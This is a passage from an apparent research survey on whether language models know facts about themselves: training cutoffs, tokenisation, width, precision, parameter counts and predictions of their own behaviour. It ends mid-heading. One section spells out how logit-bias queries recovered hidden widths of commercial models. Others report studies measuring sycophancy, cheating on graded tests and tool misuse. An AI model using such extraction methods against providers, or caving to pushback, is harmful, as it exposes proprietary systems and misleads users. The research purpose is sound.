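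The main reason is that new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. Other sites copy Wikipedia articles and leave them unchanged for years, so a 2023 crawl of the web collects those old copies. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.

Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses copies that differ in spacing, footnote numbers or a few edits. One collection excluded Wikipedia's own site but still included Wikipedia articles from other sites. Removing duplicates can also make the effective cutoff earlier. The Pile deliberately includes its 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and a model trained after developers removed the repeats fitted older versions better.

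Pęzik and colleagues suggest that multiple cutoffs may also arise when a model is first trained with an early cutoff and then trained on a smaller amount of newer text. They think this could explain why Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on questions about news up to February 2023, 0.93 on news from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later news. Yet in their results, scores drop in the same two weeks of February 2023 for eleven models from nine developers, and so many separate training schedules are unlikely to coincide. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web text that all developers collect, would explain the shared date more simply.

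### Why self-reported dates are often early

People keep writing about events for years, so training data contains relatively little about the months just before it was collected. A model that estimated its cutoff from how much it knew about each period might therefore guess too early a date. Cheng and colleagues found that old versions of documents outnumber new ones, which makes this plausible.

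But thin coverage cannot explain the largest errors. Grok-4 averaged 1.67 out of 2 on news up to November 2024, with no changepoint before then, yet it gave its cutoff as October 2023. For gpt-oss-120b, the measured drop in scores came two years after the cutoff it gave. If either model had used its knowledge of later events to estimate its cutoff, it would have had plenty of evidence against the date it gave.

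The particular dates suggest instead that the models are repeating statements from their training data. gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, which is OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Five models from four other developers gave GPT-4o's stated cutoff, October 2023, as their own: Grok-3, Grok-4, Amazon's Nova Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Ministral 8B. Some models similarly give another model's name as their own. Repeating learned statements would also make the dates too early more often than too late, because documents about AI systems in the training data mostly describe older models.

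Correct answers may have the same origin. Llama 3.3 gave exactly the date its maker gives for the end of training, although both benchmarks showed its knowledge ending earlier. If it had inferred the date from what it knew, it should have given an earlier one. GPT-4o's answer fits its maker's date and the news questions equally well, so that answer doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

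DeepSeek-R1 is a better candidate for inference because DeepSeek published no cutoff date that it could repeat. It writes out its reasoning before answering, so it could have listed recent events and found the latest one. Two related models with the same measured cutoff, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave dates nine or ten months too early. However, DeepSeek may have included the right date in R1's post-training data without publishing it. Grok-4 and gpt-oss-120b also reason in writing, but their dates were far off. To separate recall from inference, an experimenter could train copies of one model on the same news but with different stated cutoffs, then check which date each copy gives.

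## Recovering architecture, size and tokenisation

A model's cutoff date affects which events it has information about, so the model could in principle estimate the date from that information. Most architectural choices have much less visible effects. To infer a fact about its architecture, a model would need some trace of that fact in its outputs or activations, and would also have to interpret the trace correctly.

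Recent models are not very good at connecting architectures with their effects. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models a synthetic dataset and three recipes for training a network on it, and asked which recipe would work best. When the recipes differed only in architecture, the leading models chose correctly 58% to 61% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 38%. Random guessing would score 33%. When the recipes differed only in the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, the leading models reached 85% to 87%. The models could read each architecture in full in this test, so they will probably find it even harder to infer an unseen architecture from behaviour.

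The accuracy a self-report needs to show privileged access varies greatly from fact to fact. Outsiders can determine some architectural facts exactly, so a model's report of those facts could at best be equally accurate. They can do little more than guess at other facts, such as the number of layers in a closed model.

### Tokenisation

Tokenisation leaves the clearest trace in ordinary text. The tokeniser splits text into tokens and passes the model a number for each one, so the model never receives the letters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives this as the reason models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" until recently. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that a model can count the letters in a word only if it has learned separately which letters each token contains. If "strawberry" is split into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model must have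 learned that these tokens contain one, zero and two r's.

Awkward splits can affect a model's inferences as well as its spelling. The tokeniser of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, may break "unhappiness" into "unh", "app" and "iness", which hides the word's structure. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives this example and a case in which a small change of wording corrected a model's judgement about whether one sentence followed from another.

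The splits also differ between models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in Fuyu and nine in early Llama models. A model could therefore collect its own spelling mistakes and look for the tokeniser that best explains them. However, anyone with the transcripts could do the same, and this evidence gets weaker as models learn to spell.

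Many developers publish their tokenisers, so outsiders rarely need to infer them from a model's mistakes. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), developers do this partly because they charge by the token and customers want to check the count. Anyone with the published file can compute exactly how the tokeniser splits any word. A model that correctly describes its own tokens may have learned the answer from documents about that file.

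Even so, tokenisation is probably the architectural fact that a model can most easily read from its activations. The tokeniser splits some words into more pieces than others, and each piece occupies its own position in the computation, whereas the number of layers is the same for every word. An outside model with a different tokeniser receives the same word in different pieces.

An early result suggests that models make poor use of this information. *Can I understand what I create?* (2024) expected counting words to be easy for models because they process text one token at a time. But when the experimenters asked GPT-4 for 100 paragraphs with lengths from 50 to 149 words, its accuracy on the total count was only 3%. GPT-4 is an old model, and words are not tokens. A better test would be to train copies of one model with different unpublished tokenisers, ask each copy how it splits particular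 words, and have an outside model make the same judgements from each copy's text. No one appears to have published such a test.

### Context length, layers and experts

A model's context length is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. A model reading a conversation of 300,000 tokens can conclude that its limit is at least that high, but so can anyone who knows the conversation's length. Finding the upper limit is harder for the model because it never receives text that the software removes beforehand. An outsider can send longer and longer inputs until the service rejects one or the model stops responding to text at the beginning of the input.

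There is no known signal from which a model could infer how many layers it has. Without special training, models seem unable to report even a deliberate disturbance within their layers. The eight open models in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* did no better than chance at telling whether one had occurred. An outsider who sees only text has no good way to count layers either, so a model could do better without being very accurate, provided it had a source of information other than documents about its design.

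Whether a model uses experts is also constant. Geiping's trained models could often name the expert a layer had ranked highest for a token, but the questions already implied that the layer had experts. An untrained model has no obvious way to distinguish a layer that routes tokens to experts from one that processes every token with the same weights.

### How output scores reveal a model's width

Outsiders have recovered the exact width of some language models, which the models themselves probably cannot report. A model's width, d, is how many numbers it uses to represent each token as the token passes between layers. Two 2024 papers describe similar methods for finding it: *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta).

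The method depends on how a model scores possible next tokens. The last layer produces a list h of d numbers, which the model multiplies by a fixed matrix W with one row for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d

Here z is the list of scores and w₁ to w_d are the columns of W. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while d is usually a few thousand. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same d columns, so the lists from any number of prompts span at most d dimensions, or d + 1 if the model also adds a constant to each token's score.

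Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). An observer who knows none of this sends three prompts.

| Prompt | Last-layer numbers (hidden) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (4, 3) | (4, 3, 7, 5) |

The scores for C are the sum of those for A and B. Any further prompt would also produce a combination of the lists for A and B, because the third score in every list is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. The observer can therefore conclude that the width is two.

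Real scores contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. Both groups computed singular values, which measure how much the lists vary along each independent direction, and looked for the point where these values drop sharply. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the number of large singular values stopped growing at about 2,048, the model's true width. Carlini and colleagues recovered the widths of five of six open models to within one. The method gave 757 instead of 768 for GPT-2 Small, but further analysis showed that this model uses only 757 dimensions.

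Commercial services did not provide complete lists of scores. They typically returned only the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the top five tokens. A token's log-probability equals its score minus an amount that is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores.

The services also let users add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. A large bonus B could push four unlikely tokens into the top five alongside the likeliest token, R. If yᵢ and y_R are the returned log-probabilities for one of those four tokens and for R, then

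zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Repeating this for other tokens gives as many relative scores as the observer needs, and the width calculation works with relative scores too.

In this way, Carlini and colleagues found the widths of three OpenAI models for a dollar or two each: 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. OpenAI confirmed that these were exactly right. It also confirmed the results for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but asked the researchers not to publish them.

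Finlayson and colleagues published their own estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width. Using nearly 6,000 score lists, they found a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the width was actually 4,096, because faulty outputs would raise the count and developers usually choose powers of two. The guess may be right, but babbage-002's width of 1,536 is not a power of two.

Width gives only a rough idea of total size. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around seven billion parameters, but a model with many experts could have far more at the same width. Carlini and colleagues also saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond the last layer.

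OpenAI and Google changed their services after Carlini and colleagues told them about the method. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that as of 3 March, logit bias still affected which tokens the model produced but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on commercial models, also reports that providers restricted these features.

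Some providers still return log-probabilities. In October 2025, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* reported that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering them, and only for a handful of models. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models as returning the top 20. But an observer would need many more than 20 per prompt, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to obtain them without logit bias.

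A model answering a question cannot use this method on itself. Its scores determine the next token, but only that token is added to the text it reads next. To use the method, the model would have to store thousands of score lists and work out how many were independent, which ordinary processing does not require.

### Numerical precision

Computers store each number with a limited number of bits. Providers often use fewer bits per number, a step called quantisation, because a 4-bit or 8-bit version of a model is cheaper to run than the 16-bit original. The coarser rounding slightly changes the model's computations.

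Outsiders can detect this rounding if they have log-probabilities. The method in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, relies on the service subtracting the same amount from every score. For example, suppose a format can store only multiples of 0.25, and three tokens have scores of 5, 4.25 and 2.75. If the service subtracts 5.6, it returns −0.6, −1.35 and −2.85. None of these is a multiple of 0.25, but adding 0.6 to each gives 0, −0.75 and −2.25, which are all multiples of 0.25. If the scores came from a finer format, there would probably be no number that could be added to 20 of them to make them all multiples of 0.25. Real formats have unevenly spaced values, so the method has to search for the right number to add.

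Zhang and colleagues could reliably distinguish four number formats using 20 log-probabilities from a single request. They found 32-bit scores in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and 16-bit scores in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These results apply only to the final scores, since a provider could store the rest of the model in another format.

Text alone contains much weaker evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that classifiers did no better than random guessing at distinguishing text from four open models from text from their 8-bit versions. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), three statistical tests all failed to reliably detect the 8-bit versions of two of the three models tested. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) detected when a 4-bit version replaced a 16-bit one, but only with certain prompts and models. The successful prompts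 allowed many different replies, so small changes in probability were more likely to affect the text.

A model examining its own writing would have the same weak evidence. Its activations might be better evidence, since rounding affects them directly. But a 4-bit model has never run at 16 bits, so it has no record of what its activations would have been without the extra rounding.

*Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) (the title uses the medical term for being unaware of one's own impairment) tested whether open models were aware of their own numerical precision, which the experimenters had set. Accuracy at classifying the models' responses stayed around chance, even with the layer that had done best on validation data. The experimenters also trained four 16-bit models on 42,000 examples to recognise the precision of the model that had produced a given text. Success would not show privileged access,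 because the trained model would be relying on text that any observer could read.

### Estimating size from text

A model's size shows more clearly in its text because storing facts takes up parameters. In earlier experiments, language models could store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits to specify, so storing a billion unrelated founding years would take about 2.25 billion parameters even at four bits per parameter.

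Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, turned this into a way to estimate the size of closed models. The test has 1,311 usable questions at seven levels of obscurity, covering facts such as when a little-known museum opened or what a rarely cited computer scientist works on. Li chose facts that a model has to remember because it cannot work them out.

Li then tested 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

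accuracy = constant + 0.159 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. To check the method, Li removed one model at a time and predicted its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, so for an estimate of one trillion parameters it runs from about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion.

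The shallow slope makes the estimates sensitive to anything else that affects the score. A five-point change doubles the estimated size. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 1.3 trillion parameters, but for the later Opus 4.8 it was 236 billion, and Li attributes the difference to more frequent refusals. For models that often decline to answer, the estimates are better read as lower bounds.

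Written reasoning, by contrast, can make a model seem larger than it is. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy by 17.3 points, which corresponds to a twelvefold increase in size on Li's line, although reasoning adds no parameters.

For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while the number active for each token explained 41%. This makes sense if experts that are inactive for one token still store facts that the model uses for others.

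*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it remembers the wording of well-known texts. Nearly every large training collection contains works such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, so differences in how well models remember them should mostly reflect size. Nikolić took fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 popular texts and asked models for the next word. Nikolić also used four obscure recent texts to measure how well each model could predict words without having memorised the passage.

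These tests gave 444 measurements per model, which Nikolić compressed into a single index, z, that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The fitted formula is

size in billions of parameters = 41.18 × exp(0.62z)

so raising z by one multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. The calibration used 19 dense models (models without experts) with 8 to 405 billion parameters. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two.

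The method gives only lower bounds for mixture-of-experts models, because each prediction uses only some of their parameters. Nikolić set the bound at half the formula's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the new model clearly outperformed, whichever was higher. The bounds were valid for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models, but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Without halving, the formula gave WizardLM-2 8x22B 302 billion parameters, when it has 176 billion.

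The two methods can give very different size estimates for the same closed model, as the table shows (in billions of parameters). Li's figures for the two Claude models come from runs with written reasoning, while Nikolić turned it off for all models.

| Model | Li's estimate | Li's 90% interval | Nikolić's formula | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2,200 | 677–6,900 | 122 | 111 |
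| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,600 | 503–5,100 | 866 | 433 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,100 | 334–3,400 | 163 | 111 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 | 240–2,500 | 563 | 405 |

Every lower bound is compatible with Li's interval, but GPT-4.1 is the largest of the four models by Li's estimate and the smallest by Nikolić's formula. The formula assumes a dense model, so part of the difference could be explained if GPT-4.1 is a mixture-of-experts model with many experts. Li's estimates above one trillion parameters are also less certain than the intervals suggest, because only two of the calibration models were that large.

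If closed models behave like the open ones that Li tested, a model's report of its own size would typically have to be within a factor of about 1.5 of the true figure to match these methods. A model could try to estimate its size from how many obscure facts it knows, but it would need the right answers and a set of other models for comparison. Its impression of what it knows would be a poor substitute for a score, since GPT-5 usually gave correct answers about facts it said it did not know in the experiment by Qian and colleagues.

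### What models say when asked

Early tests overstated how much language models knew about their own architecture. In an experiment reported in an appendix to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of two-choice technical questions about itself. However, many of the questions applied to language models in general. One asked whether Frank Rosenblatt, a neural network pioneer, or Frank Sinatra had been more relevant to GPT-4's development.

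Even the questions about technical details needed little self-knowledge. One asked whether the model's network used 8-bit integers or 64-bit floating-point numbers. The answer key was written for models similar to Anthropic's, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's architecture. The score therefore shows how often GPT-4 chose the answer that fits a typical language model, and any well-informed outside model could do the same.

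Open-ended questions produce much more detail. Khadangi collected the designs in ten sessions with each of six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. The designs were broadly similar across the 60 sessions. Most combined ideas from published research, such as a persistent internal workspace, several kinds of memory, specialised modules and extra computation for harder problems.

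Most sessions with a given model produced similar outlines, but typically one or two in ten were much more detailed. In one of these, GPT-6 Astra wrote that it could not inspect its full implementation, then specified a design with 128 working slots and up to 32 rounds of processing. Grok 4.6's design had 48 blocks and 64 experts. A reader who saw only the diagram could easily mistake it for a leaked specification.

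In all 20 of their sessions, the two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, proposed a design that reads raw bytes instead of using a conventional tokeniser. They may have noticed a weakness of their own, or they may have repeated an idea they had learned. Published work describes the same idea, and two models from one company probably share much of their training. Khadangi could not tell which explanation was right.

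The answers also depended on the prompts' framing. When Khadangi removed the imagined audience from the prompts but still asked for an architecture, the designs varied much more and no longer converged. A model's real architecture would have been the same in both conditions, so the original agreement is weak evidence of self-knowledge. However, Khadangi judged the similarity of the designs by reading them rather than with a numerical measure.

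None of this shows that the models were wrong about themselves, because the prompts mostly asked them to describe the design they would prefer, not the one they had. Khadangi also had no access to the real architectures, so he could not check what the models said about their present limitations. Some of Gemini's replies described features of the preferred design as if the current model already had them.

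Open models would avoid this problem because their architectures are public, but they could then get the answers from documents. Apart from the work on numerical precision, no published experiment appears to have asked open models about their layer count, size or tokenisation and compared their answers with those of an outside model given the same information. There is therefore no direct evidence for or against models having privileged access to these facts.

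### Agents that measure themselves

A model that can use software tools could estimate its own size without introspection. Li has published the questions and testing software, which work through an ordinary API (a programming interface for sending requests to a model). An agent could send the questions to the model it runs on, score the replies and read the estimated size off Li's line. Another agent that sent the same questions to the same API would get essentially the same replies and the same estimate, so the first agent gains nothing from being the model under test.

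The first agent may even find the task harder, because it must know which model to test. If it has learned the wrong name, as some models have, it will measure another model and attribute the result to itself. To identify itself first, it could use a tool such as LLMmap, which was also built for outsiders and, according to *From Models to Services*, can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges.

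An agent that knows its model's name may still examine the wrong system, because providers can serve altered versions of a model. Li cites a study in which 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's original weights. An agent that ran on one service and tested another could accurately measure a model slightly different from itself.

An agent on the same machine as its model might be able to learn about its architecture more directly, for example by reading the layer count from a configuration file. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a program on the same server as a model could recover the sizes of all the model's hidden layers. But any program with the same permissions could do this, so the agent would not have privileged access to its architecture, even if it knew more about it than most outsiders do.

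## Predicting one's own behaviour

Researchers have often compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with an outside model's, but they have rarely made this comparison for reports about architecture, which are harder to check. A self-prediction is a model's forecast of its own output on a prompt it has not yet answered, and a cross-prediction is an outside model's forecast of that output. If models have privileged access to their own behaviour, self-predictions should be more accurate than cross-predictions made with the same information.

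### Forecasting a single answer

Binder and colleagues made the best-known positive claim in 2024. They asked models to suppose that they had received a certain prompt, such as an unfinished Wikipedia passage, and to give the second character of their response. They asked for a property of the response because a model could produce the full response by ignoring the word "suppose" and completing the passage. They also asked whether the model would continue a series with an even number, and whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without written reasoning. They then gave it the prompt alone in a separate conversation to see what it did.

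Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always gave the most common answer to each type of question. The experimenters trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own answers, drawn from six datasets, and tested it on six others. The models had to predict the same properties of their answers in both sets. For example, a model trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia continuations was tested on predicting the second character of its answer when asked for the next animal in a list. GPT-4o's accuracy on the new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

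This rise could have come from habits that any observer could notice in the training examples, so Binder and colleagues trained other models on the same facts.

| Model predicted | Self-prediction | Cross-prediction | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 70B) | 12.8 |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, so ability cannot explain why Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did. More data would probably not have closed the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 training examples. The advantage also remained when the experimenters chose prompts on which behaviour was equally varied before and after training, to check whether training had made the models easier to predict. GPT-4 showed a similar advantage, but the older GPT-3.5's was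 only 0.8 points.

A second test measured how well models predict the probabilities of their own answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%, and a well-calibrated model would give those probabilities when asked about that character. The training examples included only the most likely answer, not the probabilities of the alternatives. On the animal task, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 8.7 percentage points for models trained to predict themselves, compared with 21.3 for outside models trained on the same facts and 23.0 for untrained models. Llama improved less on other properties.

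Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour to test whether its predictions about itself would change too. They took a GPT-4o model already trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, none of which asked the model to predict what it would do. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about itself in the first round of training, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often. Still, 35.4% is low, and many of the predictions matched neither behaviour.

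### Simulation and its limits

Binder and colleagues propose self-simulation as the mechanism. Asked for the second character of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might work out in its earlier layers that it would continue with "Fuji", then extract the "u" in its later layers. It would be using the machinery that normally produces the continuation, with one more step at the end. This would explain the calibration result, since that machinery produces probabilities for several continuations, and why predictions changed along with behaviour. The experimenters did not look inside the models to check.

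Self-simulation would also explain some failures. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. Each token of a long response depends on the earlier ones, and a model cannot work through hundreds of tokens internally before giving a one-word prediction. GPT-4o failed to predict even the third word of a response.

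A model can also predict its own behaviour without having any advantage over an outsider. One task was to predict whether a model would abandon its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", a form of sycophancy. Llama predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but GPT-4o, trained on the same records, predicted Llama's reaction correctly 76.5% of the time. Training on self-prediction improved models' performance on a closely related test of predicting their own tokens, but not consistently on other tests of self-knowledge, and it did not make them better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

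### Is a model just very similar to itself?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer a different explanation for results like these. Models tend to predict similar models well, and every model is most similar to itself. GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and design, so each might predict the other badly for that reason alone. To show introspection, a model would have to predict its own behaviour better than a nearly identical model could predict it.

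They tested this with 21 open models from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were very different from each other, while others were versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The first experiment used pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, of which only one was grammatical. The experimenters measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure came from the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences:

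Δdirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

For the other measure, Δmeta, they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable. They calculated how strongly its answer favoured S₁ and, when the question showed both sentences, averaged over the two possible orders. They then correlated each model's Δmeta with every model's Δdirect, including its own, across many sentence pairs. If a model introspects, its Δmeta should correlate with its own Δdirect more strongly than the similarity between models would predict.

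The models answered the grammar questions well by either measure, but the two measures correlated only weakly, never above 0.25 even within a single model. More similar models predicted each other better. But once Song and colleagues accounted for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected, and if anything slightly worse. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which had no right answer that could have made all the models agree.

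This is a better control for similarity than Binder and colleagues used, but it tests a different kind of question. "Which is the better English sentence?" is a question about English. A model can answer it without consulting its own probabilities, which are an imperfect guide because they also depend on how common the words are. The models also had no training in reporting on themselves, and the models in the earlier study had shown little self-knowledge before such training. The null result therefore does not refute the earlier positive result, which similarity might still explain.

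*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that similarity matters after training too. The experimenters trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular directions inside Llama-3.1-8B, and scored the descriptions from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 when describing itself, clearly higher than Qwen3-8B, a model from another company, which scored 70.3, but no higher than its close relative Llama-3-8B, which scored 77.0. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 despite being far larger, but 74.1 when the experimenters first learned a mapping between its activations and those of Llama-3.1-8B.

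In Lindsey's reading, which fits both sets of results, a model predicts itself better than other models do because it has access to its own learned abstractions, the internal concepts it uses to process text. This does not show that the model is explicitly aware of how it processes anything. A model that answers "u" because it was about to write "Fuji" is using its own concepts without examining them. On this view, similarity and privileged access are compatible explanations, because a very similar model has nearly the same concepts and can therefore also predict the model well. The self-prediction advantage does not establish the second-order process that *Can LLMs Introspect?* requires.

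### Conflicting results with hints

In a more practical test, an experimenter adds a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the model has to say how its answer would change without the hint. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to do this for its own answers and Llama-3.1-8B to do it for Qwen's. After training, Qwen's descriptions were exactly right 83.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before training, while Llama's were exactly right 58.1% of the time.

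Part of this large gap may arise because an exactly right description includes the option Qwen would choose without the hint. Qwen can find that option by answering the question, but Llama has to guess it, and Llama's own answer will often be different. The gap was smaller for predicting whether the answer would change at all (87.0 against 70.5, on a score that balances cases where it changes and cases where it doesn't), although being able to find its own answer helps Qwen there too.

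*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested models' explanations of their behaviour instead of their predictions of it. It gave outside models an explanation of one model's behaviour and measured how much this helped them predict what that model would do. The model's own explanations helped more than those from models in other families, even stronger ones. Some models might have had an advantage from seeing their own written reasoning, but the effect also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write any. Since every outside explainer came from a different family, similarity could again account for the result.

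*Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage with the two models Li and colleagues used. Its training data came from real conversations in which an investigating model had identified odd behaviour, edited the prompt and measured whether the behaviour went away. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies, but in one of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". For each target model, both Qwen and Llama were trained on nearly 24,000 claims about the effects of such edits.

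The paper offers three possible explanations for why the results differ, but does not establish which is right. The advantage may be fragile and depend on the models and the task. A model may also have to learn how the target generally behaves before it can learn to use its own internal states, which would take much more data for varied conversations than for one kind of hint. Finally, the trick that works for multiple-choice questions may be hard to use on a yes-or-no claim about a long reply, because the model cannot quickly produce the reply it would have written.

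### Forecasting a tendency

For safety, a model's tendencies, such as how often it would lie under pressure, usually matter more than any single answer. Blandfort and Pawar tested how well models predict their own tendencies, using nine behavioural evaluations that included sycophancy, demographic bias, cheating on a graded test and misuse of tools. They tested nine models and ran three of them both with and without written reasoning, for a total of twelve configurations.

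Each evaluation had a set of conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition was a school or university subject, and the experimenters measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when a user pushed back. The model then predicted its rate for each condition. The main score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which shows whether the model could identify the subjects in which it was more likely to give in. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted from a description that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. This prediction scored zero because it did not distinguish between subjects.

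The experimenters varied what the predictor saw and whom the question was about.

| Information given | Who the answer was about, or who gave it | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | Capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | An outside model (Claude Sonnet 4) | +0.28 |
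| The exact test items | The model itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | Capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | No question asked | +0.53 |

More information improved self-predictions, but a question about AI agents in general worked at least as well as a question about the model itself. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance. A model's behaviour was easier to predict from what other models said about themselves (+0.35) than from what it said about itself. However, that figure comes from averaging many models' answers, and an average has less random error than any single model's answers.

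Blandfort and Pawar made a fairer, one-to-one comparison between each model's answers about itself and every model's measured behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with that of the others. The difference of 0.02 is about what one would expect if each model were describing AI assistants in general rather than itself.

Larger models did not do noticeably better. On the four evaluations where a comparison was possible, the correlation for direct self-reports was 0.02 higher for the leading models than for the smaller ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. This interval does not rule out a modest improvement.

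### How much there was to know

A low correlation could also mean that the measured rates were too noisy to predict. Suppose a model's true rate of giving in is 30% in some subject, and the experimenters test 20 questions. The sampling error is √(0.3 × 0.7/20), or about 10 percentage points. If the true rates also vary between subjects by about 10 points, then half the variation in the measured rates is noise. Even someone who knew every true rate would reach a correlation of only √0.5 ≈ 0.71, a maximum called the noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this ceiling for every model and evaluation and left out the cases where it was below 0.71. In the remaining cases, self-predictions based on the exact items typically reached 27% of the ceiling, so noise does not explain their weakness.

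Another possibility is that there was little for a model to know about itself in particular. If all models find organic chemistry harder than geography, a general description of AI will predict each of them well. To estimate how much behaviour was specific to one model, the experimenters used

1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. Dividing r_pool by c corrects for noise, and squaring the result gives the share of the real variation that the other models' behaviour accounts for. The remainder is specific to the model. With r_pool = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, the other models' behaviour accounts for 44% of the real variation, and 56% is specific to the model.

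The specific share was only about 0.04 for accuracy on knowledge questions and 0.10 for cheating on the graded test, so a failure to show self-knowledge on those evaluations means little. It reached about 0.97 on evaluations where the model acted as an airline's customer service agent and had to follow company policy under pressure. The model had much more to know about its own behaviour in these evaluations, but it saw only the opening situation of a long interaction when making its forecast, so it may have failed because it could not foresee the conversation.

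The bias evaluation avoids both problems. It measured how much an applicant's demographic group affected a model's yes-or-no decisions on matters such as loans, jobs and parole. Most of the variation was specific to the model, and the test items contained all the relevant information. Models' predictions about themselves and their predictions about AI agents in general both correlated with their behaviour at +0.26. This is probably the study's clearest evidence against privileged access to tendencies, although the results for five of the twelve models were too noisy to use in this evaluation.

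The specific share is also only an upper limit on possible self-knowledge. It depends on which other models are in the comparison, and a model may have stable quirks that it has no way to report. Self-predictions from the exact items may contain some model-specific information, since they still had a small correlation with behaviour (+0.12) after the experimenters accounted for other models' behaviour. But this correlation could come from the model reading the items in a way that the other models' average behaviour did not capture.

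### A flattering bias

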